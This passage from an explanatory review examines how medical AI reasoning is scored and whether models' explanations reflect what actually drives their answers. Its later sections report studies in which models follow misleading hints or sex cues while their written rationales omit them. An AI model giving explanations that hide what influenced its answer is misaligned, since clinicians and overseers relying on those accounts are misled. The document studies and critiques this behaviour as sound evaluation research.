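The accuracy figures do not transfer to medical question answering. A vignette is much shorter than a pathology report and probably less repetitive, and a large language model already has medical knowledge that these smaller classifiers had to learn from the reports. The problem with sufficiency still applies, because the formula uses the model's confidence in the same way for both tasks. If a model is more confident about common diseases, a clinician's rationale for a heart attack could score higher than an equally good one for a rare disorder.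 An evaluator could check whether the passage or the disease explains the score by comparing several rationales of the same length for the same case, including one chosen at random.

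## Scoring a model's written reasoning against an expert's

A marked passage comes from the case, so a program can easily check whether a model and a clinician chose the same words. Written rationales are harder to compare. "Tachycardia and hypotension point to haemorrhage" gives the same reasons as "Fast pulse and low blood pressure suggest internal bleeding", but the two sentences share only the word "and".

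### Five ways to compare two explanations

BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures word overlap. It takes the share of words in the model's text that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BLEU also penalizes texts shorter than the reference. The tachycardia sentence scores 0 because it shares no two-word run with the other sentence. "Fast pulse and low blood pressure do not suggest internal bleeding" means the opposite of that other sentence, but its BLEU is 0.59 because it shares 9 of its 11 words, 7 of 10 two-word runs, 5 of 9 three-word runs and 3 of 8 four-word runs.

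BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in context. It matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. Precision is the average similarity for the model's words, recall is the average for the reference's words, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the model writes "hypotension", the reference has "low blood pressure", and the similarity of "hypotension" is 0.5 to "low", 0.6 to "blood" and 0.8 to "pressure". Precision is 0.8, the highest of the three similarities, recall is their average, 0.63, and F1 is 0.71.

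BLEU and BERTScore can differ widely on the same explanation. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) report in *LExT* that one model's explanation of a kidney transplant study scored 0.08 on BLEU and 0.89 on BERTScore. They also tested a cruder measure of embedding similarity that uses one embedding for each whole text. A blank text scored 0.31 against a reference about morphine for heart attack pain, and "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?" scored 0.46 against the same reference. A string of computer-related nonsense scored 0.88 against an explanation of pain relief for broken ribs.

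Reasoning recall is the fraction of the reasons in the reference that a response mentions, in any wording. If the reference for the woman with abdominal pain lists three reasons, namely her rapid pulse and breathing, her low blood pressure and a possible ruptured ectopic pregnancy, a response that mentions only the last two has a recall of 2/3. Evaluators usually use a language-model judge to decide what counts as a mention. The judge is a separate model that receives the texts with instructions and outputs a verdict. A judge can also rate an explanation directly, for example from 1 to 5 for how much of the nurse's rationale it contains.

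Clinicians can do the rating themselves, but they may not agree. In *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, two clinicians reviewed 35 cases using the same form. It had seven questions about missed information, other faults and similar matters, and a five-point scale for clinical acceptability. On one yes-or-no question, both answered yes for seven cases and no for 15, and they disagreed on the other 13. They agreed on 63% of cases, but their individual rates of "yes" would produce 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the formula applied to MedPAIR, is only about 0.22. The researchers deliberately selected difficult cases, so agreement might be better on ordinary ones.

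### A triage model trained to explain itself

*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, BERTScore and a language-model judge to evaluate a triage system. The data came from Health Link 811, a telephone advice line in Alberta, Canada. For each call, a nurse had recorded a note, a rationale and one of 12 dispositions (recommendations about where to seek care), from home care to calling 911. About 171,000 calls were used for training and 9,700 for testing.

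The method addresses a mismatch between training and use. Developers usually train a model to explain the *correct* disposition, but in use it has to explain its own, which may be wrong. Reason2Decide has two stages:

1. The model learns to write the reference rationale from the note alone.
2. It learns to predict the disposition and to write a rationale when given both the note and a disposition. At first this is the correct disposition, but the model's own prediction gradually replaces it, in up to 90% of examples.

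The finished model predicts first and explains afterwards. Oddly, the target rationale in the second stage stays the same even when the prediction is wrong. If the model predicts home care for a caller who should go to an emergency department, it still learns to write the reason for going to the emergency department. This should make its text more like the reference, but it does not teach the model to explain a wrong prediction.

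Hasan and colleagues also tested two sets of research questions, PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe) and BioASQ (yes or no). The table compares their training method with the best of three other ways of training the same model, at three sizes from 77 million to 800 million parameters. All scores are out of 100.

| Task and model size | Macro F1 | Best alternative's macro F1 | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
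| Triage, small | 55.9 | 52.7 | 91.5 | 19.3 |
| Triage, base | 59.9 | 57.1 | 92.1 | 22.7 |
| Triage, large | 60.6 | 59.4 | 92.3 | 24.1 |
| PubMedQA, small | 55.0 | 53.6 | 89.3 | 6.8 |
| PubMedQA, base | 58.1 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 7.2 |
| PubMedQA, large | 60.3 | 59.9 | 89.6 | 7.6 |
| BioASQ, small | 67.6 | 66.0 | 85.1 | 3.3 |
| BioASQ, base | 68.0 | 66.3 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| BioASQ, large | 66.6 | 66.8 | 85.8 | 3.4 |

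The method improved triage decisions at every model size. Three much larger models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, scored only 23 to 28 on triage, but they had no training on the service's calls. The gains were smaller on PubMedQA. BioASQ had just 82 test questions, too few to separate scores this close. Aloe-8B, a medical model used without further training, did best on BioASQ with 79.1.

The rationale scores are harder to interpret. Qwen-3-8B judged 2,000 of the large model's triage rationales. Its average scores out of 5 were 4.80 for how much of the content came from the note, 4.43 for fit with the predicted disposition, and 2.63 for overlap with the reference. On the overlap scale, 2 means almost no overlap and 3 means some but not most. A reader who saw only the BERTScore of 92.3 would probably expect a much closer match.

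### Whose reasons the references contain

The triage data have three versions of the reference rationale. The first is the nurse's own. For one call about ear pain, it is a criterion from a telephone protocol, "Earache AND MODERATE pain OR SEVERE pain inadequately treated per guideline advice", followed by "yes". In the second version, a language model rewrote the criterion as a grammatical sentence. For the third, a language model received the note and the nurse's disposition and had to explain why the nurse chose it. It wrote that persistent severe ear pain without fever or signs of infection needs timely evaluation to prevent complications.

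For another call, the nurse's criterion was constant mild to moderate pain lasting more than two hours. The machine-written rationale cites persistent abdominal pain, bowel changes and recent confusion. Confusion would be a good reason for urgency, but the nurse did not record it as the reason. A model could closely match one of these texts and miss much of the other.

Hasan and colleagues compared all three versions using the small model and 12% of the data.

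| Reference rationale | Macro F1 | BERTScore | BLEU | Judge's overlap (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 50.1 | 91.0 | 16.5 | 2.50 |
| Nurse's own | 50.8 | 88.1 | 26.6 | 2.62 |
| Nurse's own, rewritten as a sentence | 51.1 | 90.5 | 24.0 | 2.64 |

The quality of the decisions hardly changed, but the nurses' own rationales produced the highest BLEU and the lowest BERTScore, probably because protocol criteria repeat fixed phrases in an unusual format. Comparing either score across datasets is therefore risky, because both scores depend on how the reference is written as well as on the reasons it contains.

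All triage results for the full dataset used the machine-written rationales. A high BLEU or BERTScore in these results means that the model's rationales resemble those another language model wrote to justify decisions it had already been given. In one example, Reason2Decide reproduced a machine-written rationale about a gasping infant word for word. The overlap score is ambiguous because the judge's instructions call the reference the nurse's rationale. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that no human evaluated the rationales.

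The references for the research questions come from published articles and don't record clinicians' reasoning about patients either. PubMedQA's are from research abstracts. For example, the reference for Shailya and colleagues' kidney transplant question begins "We conclude that patient and graft survival". BioASQ's are article snippets that Qwen-3-8B summarised in up to 100 words. A model that matches these references may have found the right evidence, which is a useful skill, but they contain no diagnostic reasoning for it to match.

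Only the nurses' own rationales come from the people who made the decisions. Agreement with them would show that the model can select the same protocol criterion as a nurse, which could help a service audit its calls. However, the nurse may have decided for another reason and then found a criterion that fitted.

### Recovering the reasons in published case reports

In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for fuller accounts of reasoning in medical journals. They started with 98,994 case reports and kept those containing the word "differential", since a differential diagnosis lists the conditions that might explain a patient's illness. OpenAI's o4-mini split each report into a case presentation, a numbered list of diagnostic reasons with supporting quotations, and a final diagnosis. Further filtering by o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left 14,489 cases, with 897 in the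 test set. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged the reasons relevant and true to the report in 93%.

If case *i* has a set of reference reasons Rᵢ and the model's text contains the reasons Tᵢ, recall for that case is the share of Rᵢ that also appears in Tᵢ:

recallᵢ = |Rᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

The reported score is the average over all cases. Wu and colleagues did not measure precision, the share of the model's reasons that appear in the case report, because a case report rarely lists every good reason. Counting the model's other reasons as errors would penalise sound reasoning that the report's author left out.

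In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The report reached a diagnosis of schizophrenia by ruling out a return of Wilson disease, an effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and drug use or other medical causes. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out only Wilson disease and diagnosed psychosis caused by the transplant, so its recall was 1/3. After training on other cases from the dataset, it ruled out all three and gave the right diagnosis.

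The next table shows recall and the share of cases that each model diagnosed correctly in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | 39.8% |
| m1-7b-23k | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 33.2% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% | 28.7% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on diagnosis, at 64.5%, but has no recall score because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning text. For the other models, Wu and colleagues used the text from a correct attempt whenever there was one. The recall figures therefore reflect the models' more successful reasoning rather than what a doctor would see after asking once.

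An o4-mini judge decided which reasons each text contained. A physician checked 89 of its decisions and agreed with 84, or 94%. This is reassuring about the matching, but the physician reviewed the judge's decisions instead of scoring the texts independently, which can raise agreement.

The reference reasons are affected by hindsight, like the trainees' labels in MedPAIR, because authors know the outcome when they choose which alternatives to discuss. Some reasons also depend on findings that the model never receives. In a case of sebaceous carcinoma of the breast, a rare cancer, the presentation ends with a biopsy that found ductal carcinoma in situ, a much more common diagnosis. The two reference reasons are about how the tumour cells looked and how they would react to a stain, and neither finding is in the presentation. A model could mention them only by considering sebaceous carcinoma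 and using prior knowledge of how pathologists recognise it.

To try to prevent this, Wu and colleagues instructed o4-mini to stop the presentation before the diagnosis became obvious, and Gemini to flag reasons that relied on missing findings. They accept that some unsolvable cases remain, and advise interpreting recall as adherence to patterns of reasoning seen across many clinicians, not as a single gold standard. Averaging over hundreds of authors reduces the influence of any one author's habits, but it cannot remove the hindsight they all share.

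### Longer answers and higher recall

Recall never falls when a model adds another reason. A response that lists twenty possible diagnoses, with a textbook argument against each, may well cover all three exclusions in the psychosis case without identifying them as the ones that matter. Across the models Wu and colleagues tested, recall rose with the length of the reasoning text (correlation of 0.79).

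Longer texts might contain more thorough reasoning. Recall also correlated with diagnostic accuracy, at 0.71, which suggests it measures something useful. But both correlations rest on fewer than ten models, and the stronger models tended to write more. A simple control would be to score each text against the reasons for a different patient with similar symptoms. If a long text recovers many of those too, much of its recall is due to its length.

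The newest recall figures also show that higher recall need not mean better diagnosis. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, converted clinical guidelines into small computer programs, each of which takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended decision. They used the programs to generate training questions, including some that asked how the decision would change if one fact were different. On MedCaseReasoning, the resulting model compares with OpenAI's GPT-5.0 as follows:

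| | MedGuideX-9B | GPT-5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recall | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| Correct diagnoses | 41.4% | 55.0% |

Ranking these two models by recall would put the less accurate one first. GPT-5.0 may have used reasons that don't appear in its visible rationale, since users usually see only part of what OpenAI's reasoning models generate. Shen and colleagues built MedGuideX from Qwen3.5-9B, but the recall comparison leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, so it does not show how much of MedGuideX's score came from the guidelines.

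Two physicians preferred MedGuideX's rationales when they compared anonymous pairs from 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Leaving out ties, they chose MedGuideX 92% of the time for completeness, 85% for grounding in the case, 79% for valid reasoning and 52% for clarity. Recall therefore seems to capture something that physicians value in an explanation. The comparison excluded the cases that MedGuideX got wrong, which were the majority.

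### Judges with and without an expert's checklist

MedThink-Bench shows how much a judge depends on having a reference. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which contains 500 difficult questions from ten existing datasets. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models answered the questions with a chain of thought, and medical professionals scored each chain by the share of necessary steps it contained.

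Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with three kinds of automatic score:

| Automatic score | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, given the experts' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, without the steps | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Text similarity, including BLEU and BERTScore | −0.17 to 0.45 |

Without the steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps a good answer needed and how many the model had supplied. It scored all twelve models between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. BERTScore gave its highest score to Med42-70B, which the experts ranked last.

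These results support the objection that judges reward fluent text. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* that models trained on unchecked reasoning can produce text that reads well but contains logical flaws, and that training on rationales may teach a model their style without the underlying medicine. However, the effect probably isn't only one of style, because when Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on case reports, its accuracy within ten attempts rose by almost 15 points, while its recall rose by only three.

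An expert checklist gives the judge something more specific than fluency to look for. The high correlation is less surprising given that the professionals and the judge both checked whether each annotated step appeared in the text. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini can replace people at this matching task, but not that the checklist measures good reasoning. The task took the professionals about 62 hours and a judge about five. Not every model is a suitable judge. On the same set of rationales, seven capable judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small ones gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89.

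One of the paper's examples shows that a model can match most of the experts' steps but miss the one that decides the answer. A man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops pneumonia, and the question asks which microorganism is the most likely cause. The experts' steps are that his fever and white cell count suggest a bacterial infection, that he probably caught it in hospital, and that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like him. Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two steps but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, and it scored 2/3. The step it missed is the only one that distinguishes *Staphylococcus aureus* from the other bacteria on the list.

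Llama also described the white cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although it is within the normal adult range. The judge looks only for the experts' steps, so the score does not penalize mistakes like this one. The experts' own step treats the same normal count as a sign of infection.

Equal weighting may help explain why reasoning scores and accuracy diverged. MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score, 0.77, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, 69%, but a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers can come with partly correct rationales, and right answers with flawed ones. A model can also earn many points for background steps that do not decide the question, or lose points by leaving out steps too obvious to write down.

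### More than one good route

Two competent doctors can reach the same diagnosis through different findings. For the woman with abdominal pain, one might start from the missed period and the other from the low blood pressure. If the expert's reasoning includes only the blood pressure, a model that reasons from the missed period loses a point for a defensible argument. The judgement studies suggest that this will be common, because doctors with similar training often weight the same cues very differently.

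Some steps are necessary however a clinician reasons. Nobody should send this woman home without considering a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, whichever finding suggested it. Recall is a reasonable measure when the checklist contains only such steps, but neither MedCaseReasoning nor MedThink-Bench separates essential steps from optional ones when calculating the score.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, make that separation. Before seeing any responses, the people who write a case have to specify its critical findings, its acceptable alternatives and any error that would endanger the patient. Raters then score the response from 1 to 5 on seven areas, such as factual accuracy, diagnostic reasoning and handling of uncertainty, with a written description for most scores. For completeness, the descriptions include:

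- 5: the response covers every required component, or a defensible equivalent.
- 3: it covers all the critical components but omits some supporting steps.
- 2: it omits one critical component, which weakens or changes the conclusion.

The pneumonia answer would probably get a 2, because the missing step changed the conclusion. The misread white cell count would be scored separately, under factual accuracy. Efficiency also has its own score. Listing twenty irrelevant diagnoses would lower that score, but extra explanation that clarifies a decision would not. A dangerous error gets a separate flag, which stays even if the other scores are good.

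The rubric also has a rule against hindsight. Raters judge a list of possible diagnoses by the information available at that point in the case and may not mark it down just because the eventual diagnosis was not listed first. Raters therefore could not expect a model to cite the breast tumour's microscopic appearance before the presentation had described it.

The rubric is easier to defend mainly because little is claimed for it. It covers only expressed reasoning, and each score applies to one response to one case. Jiang and colleagues state that a score is not direct evidence of the model's internal process, its general competence or any benefit to patients.

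Even this modest claim still lacks the support it needs, because Jiang and colleagues have not tested whether different raters give the same scores or whether the scores relate to anything else that matters in medicine. Trained examiners using a similar tool to assess trainees reached only fair-to-good agreement, and the two clinicians in *MamaReason* agreed less well than that on a simple yes-or-no judgement. Jiang and colleagues recommend training the raters and piloting the rubric on 10 to 20 vignettes before using it on a large scale.

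## Experiments on whether models use the reasons they give

A checklist can show that a response contains good reasons, but not that the model's answer depended on them. To test whether it did, researchers edit the question and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should. Several teams have done this with medical exam questions, and most conclude that models often do not use the reasons they give.

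Redundant evidence and random variation can also produce similar results. Redundant evidence can hide the effect of deleting a finding. Random variation arises because a language model normally picks each word at random, favoring more probable words, so it may answer the same question differently the second time. An experimenter who edits the question between runs may wrongly attribute the change to the edit.

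### Comparing what affects the answer with what the explanation cites

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared how much each cue affected a model's answers with how often the model's explanations cited it. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the cues in a question, such as the patient's vital signs. It then rewrites the question once for each cue, removing that cue and keeping everything else the same.
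2. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
3. The researchers estimate each cue's *causal effect*, which is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the cue is missing.
4. They estimate its *explanation-implied effect*, which is the share of explanations that present the cue as an influence. GPT-4o decides which explanations do so.
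5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the cues in a question.

If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and q(y) its probability when the cue is missing, then:

causal effect = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y)/p(y))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a triage model outputs "emergency" in 90% of runs on a full note and "not urgent" in the rest. If removing a cue lowers the "emergency" share to 60%, the causal effect is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. If the share falls only to 80%, the effect is 0.04. "Emergency" is still the most common answer in both cases, so a test that recorded only the most common answer would miss both effects.

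A score of 1 means that explanations cite cues in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means that they favour the less influential cues. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) 0.34 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) 0.30. The intervals are too wide to rank the models, with Claude's running from 0.01 to 0.59.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure is 88/55 and her pulse is 55. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented and "noted to be anorexic", but she insists that she is fat and refuses more fluids and, later, meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment, and the options include cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care.

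| Cue | Claude: causal effect | Claude: share of explanations citing it | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Claude's explanations never mentioned the woman's mental status, although it had the largest effect of any cue in the question. They nearly always mentioned two cues that had much smaller effects.

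Only the omission is strong evidence against the explanations. The vital signs may have had a small effect because the collapse and the anorexia supported the same answer, in which case citing them was not misleading. Redundancy cannot explain the effect of 0.32, though, because removing the cue did change the answers. With 50 answers to each version, chance is also unlikely to explain it. The edit itself is still open to doubt, because the sentence that calls the woman alert also calls her anorexic. The effect can be attributed to her mental status only if GPT-4o left the rest of that sentence unchanged.

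An experiment from outside medicine avoids that problem by swapping information instead of deleting it. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they exchanged the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the other candidate, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never sex.

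The overall scores are less informative than these individual omissions. GPT-4o's answers to the cheerleader question hardly changed when any one of the three cues was removed, so its score depends on differences between very small effects. Matton and colleagues rescale the effects within each question before correlating them, so small differences count as much as large ones.

This may explain why *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that applied the same measure to 20 MedQA questions, concluded that faithfulness falls as accuracy rises. Without example questions in the prompt, accuracy and faithfulness were 92% and 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini, 78% and 0.22 for Llama-3-70B, and 44% and 0.29 for Llama-3-8B. If a model answers so reliably that no single deletion matters, its measured effects are mostly noise, and noise pulls a correlation towards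 zero. The estimates are also very uncertain. Across three models and six ways of prompting, only two of the 18 intervals exclude zero.

### Deleting the evidence that a model cites

A simpler test is to delete each piece of evidence a model cites and count how often its answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction marker and asked the question again.

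| Model | Correct at first | Deletions that changed the answer | Deletions that spoiled a correct answer | Deletions that corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Deleting steps harmed more answers than it corrected in all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite. They subtract the rate of corrected answers from the rate of answers made wrong and get a negative number for every model, but the two rates have different denominators. ChatGPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and eight wrong. Deletion made 5% of the 92 wrong, which is 4.6 questions, and corrected 31% of the eight, which is about 2.5. The same calculation for the other two models gives losses of about 9.5 and 8 questions and gains of about 2 and 2.4. The paper's results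 table also shows accuracy falling for all three models.

The rate of changed answers is low, but this result has more than one possible explanation. In the example that Afolabi and colleagues give, a baby boy has "recurrent bacterial infections", silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The redaction marker replaces the first phrase, but the next sentence says that he has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections", so the model still has the fact that the experiment was meant to remove. Even removing every mention of the infections would leave the hair and the blood cells, which also point to the correct diagnosis, Chediak-Higashi syndrome.

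Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions and six models. Each model gave clinical concepts as reasons for its answer. The researchers deleted each concept's explicit mention from the question, asked again, and called the concept causal if the answer changed. By this measure, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal.

A worked example from Bolla and colleagues shows a problem with the count. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother took lithium and drank alcohol. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, and cited five concepts. Bolla and colleagues counted three of them as causal: "cardiac anomalies", "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism".

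The vignette as printed never mentions the last two concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The first is the diagnosis the model inferred, and the second is another name for the answer it chose. If the researchers deleted nothing, the model changed its answer to an unaltered question. If they deleted the answer option, the model could no longer choose it. Neither result shows that the concept influenced the original answer. Without these two, one concept in three is causal instead of three in five. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer to this case for one of three paraphrases with the same clinical content.

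### The correctness paradox

Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer 39.8% of the time when the original answer was wrong and 21.2% of the time when it was right. They call this the correctness paradox, because by their measure models' explanations are more faithful for wrong answers than for right ones. They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

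They describe no control in which they asked the same question again. We can estimate its result from their data, because they also asked every question ten times and recorded the share of runs, a, in which each model gave its most common answer. The chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers, which cannot be larger than a, so two runs must disagree at least 1 − a of the time.

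| Model | Minimum change from asking again | Change after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

If the deletion test used the same randomness setting as the repeated questions, at least 12% of answers on average would change without any edit, which is about half of the reported effect. For OpenBioLLM-8B, deleting a concept changed almost no more answers than repeating the question would, although its score of 28% looks better than MedGemma's 23%.

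Random variation could also create the paradox. Imagine a model whose answers never depend on the concepts it cites. It repeats its answer 95% of the time on familiar questions and 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 80% of its correct answers, but only 30% of its wrong ones, are to familiar questions. The "causal" rates would then be:

- correct answers: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%
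- wrong answers: 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 40% = 29.5%

The wrong answers seem more than twice as faithful, even though no cited concept had any effect. The rest of Bolla and colleagues' data fit this account. Across all models, deletion changed answers less often when the answers to a question were more consistent (a correlation of −0.47). For MedGemma's least consistent questions, 90% of deletions changed the answer.

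Redundant evidence may also contribute to the pattern. Exam writers usually include several findings that support the correct option, whereas a wrong answer may depend on one misread detail, which is easier to remove. Switching off the randomness would not solve the problem either, because almost any edit can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. A fair test would delete an uncited phrase of similar length as a control, and compare right and wrong answers to questions that the model answers with equal consistency. Until someone does this, the paradox is not good evidence that correct answers come with worse explanations.

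Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The researchers take this as a sign that the models reason differently. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Most of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore come from which concepts a model happens to list and how it words them.

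### Clinical edits that leave the reasoning text unchanged

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details instead of deleting them, and checked the chain of thought as well as the answer. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Nine were general or medical models with open weights, two were open models trained for longer reasoning, and three were closed (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5). The open models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect their output.

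The main analysis uses three kinds of edit. One changes the patient's age or sex, another reverses a finding ("reports fever" becomes "does not report fever"), and the third reverses a word for severity or duration, such as "mild" or "acute". Xu and colleagues recorded whether the reasoning text mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The results are for the 11 open models. Xu and colleagues did not store the closed models' reasoning text.

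| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text does not mention the new detail | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Text mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as the rate at which reasoning is disconnected from the question. The rate was similar, at 74.3%, when they detected mentions by having a language model judge the meaning of the text instead of by searching for particular words.

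But keeping the original answer was usually acceptable, and a doctor might have done the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them both thought the original answer was still right or the case was at least ambiguous.

The missing mentions are also hard to interpret because a faithful explanation should leave out details that had no influence, and a patient's age may be irrelevant to the question. The table would be easier to interpret with a control showing how often the models' explanations mentioned the *original* age, symptom or severity before the edit. If that figure were also about 10%, it would show that the models rarely mention such details, whether or not they have been edited.

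Text that contradicts the edited question is stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?" Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer, acetazolamide. Its text misstates the question regardless of which drug is correct, and a clinician could see the error without a theory of faithfulness. Counting only such contradictions would give a clearer measure than counting missing mentions.

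Redundancy cannot explain the 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed without any mention of the new detail. Much of this share comes from two models, though. The rate was 52.5% for Meditron-7B and 35.8% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Meditron-7B had an overall accuracy of only 24% and may have been reacting erratically to any change.

Xu and colleagues support their conclusion with two further tests. In one, they left the question intact but damaged the reasoning text by cutting it short, deleting a step, changing an important word, swapping steps or inserting a neutral sentence, then had the model continue from the damaged text. For 12 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that still has the question can solve it again. Stable accuracy therefore does not show that the reasoning played no part in the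 original answer. Average accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

The other test compared chain of thought with answering directly. Across nine open models, median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with chain of thought, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 12.1 points. These models evidently did not need to write out their reasoning to answer this kind of question. They might need to on harder cases, and the text could still influence an answer that the model would have reached without it. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean that the text does not drive the choice of answer, and they say that their tests do not establish that it misleads anyone.

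### Adding a misleading hint

Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by adding an influence that should not matter, such as a hint. If a model switches to a wrong answer because of the hint, redundant clinical evidence cannot be the reason, since all the original evidence is still there. A hint also points to one option, so its effect is easy to separate from random changes.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions, with B being wrong.

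| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These changes are too large and too consistent in direction to be random variation. Claude chose the hinted option in 80% of cases, whether or not its explanation acknowledged the hint.

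The models did not follow every irrelevant pattern. Afolabi and colleagues also gave them three example questions whose correct answer was always B, followed by a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that this kind of pattern misled older models, so findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

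The acknowledgement rates have three limitations. A program searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", and it may have missed subtler admissions. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and a longer or hidden chain of thought could contain an acknowledgement that the short explanation leaves out. A model might also treat an answer it is told is correct as something to justify rather than question.

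Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested that possibility by adding one of two kinds of misleading sentence to 8,627 medical questions. One kind was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other asserted that the option was correct. They compared two open models, whose full chain of thought they could read, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which shows users only its final response. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the newest model in the experiments described here.

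| Model | Chose wrong option: invented claim | Chose wrong option: bare assertion | Response omits invented claim | Response omits bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

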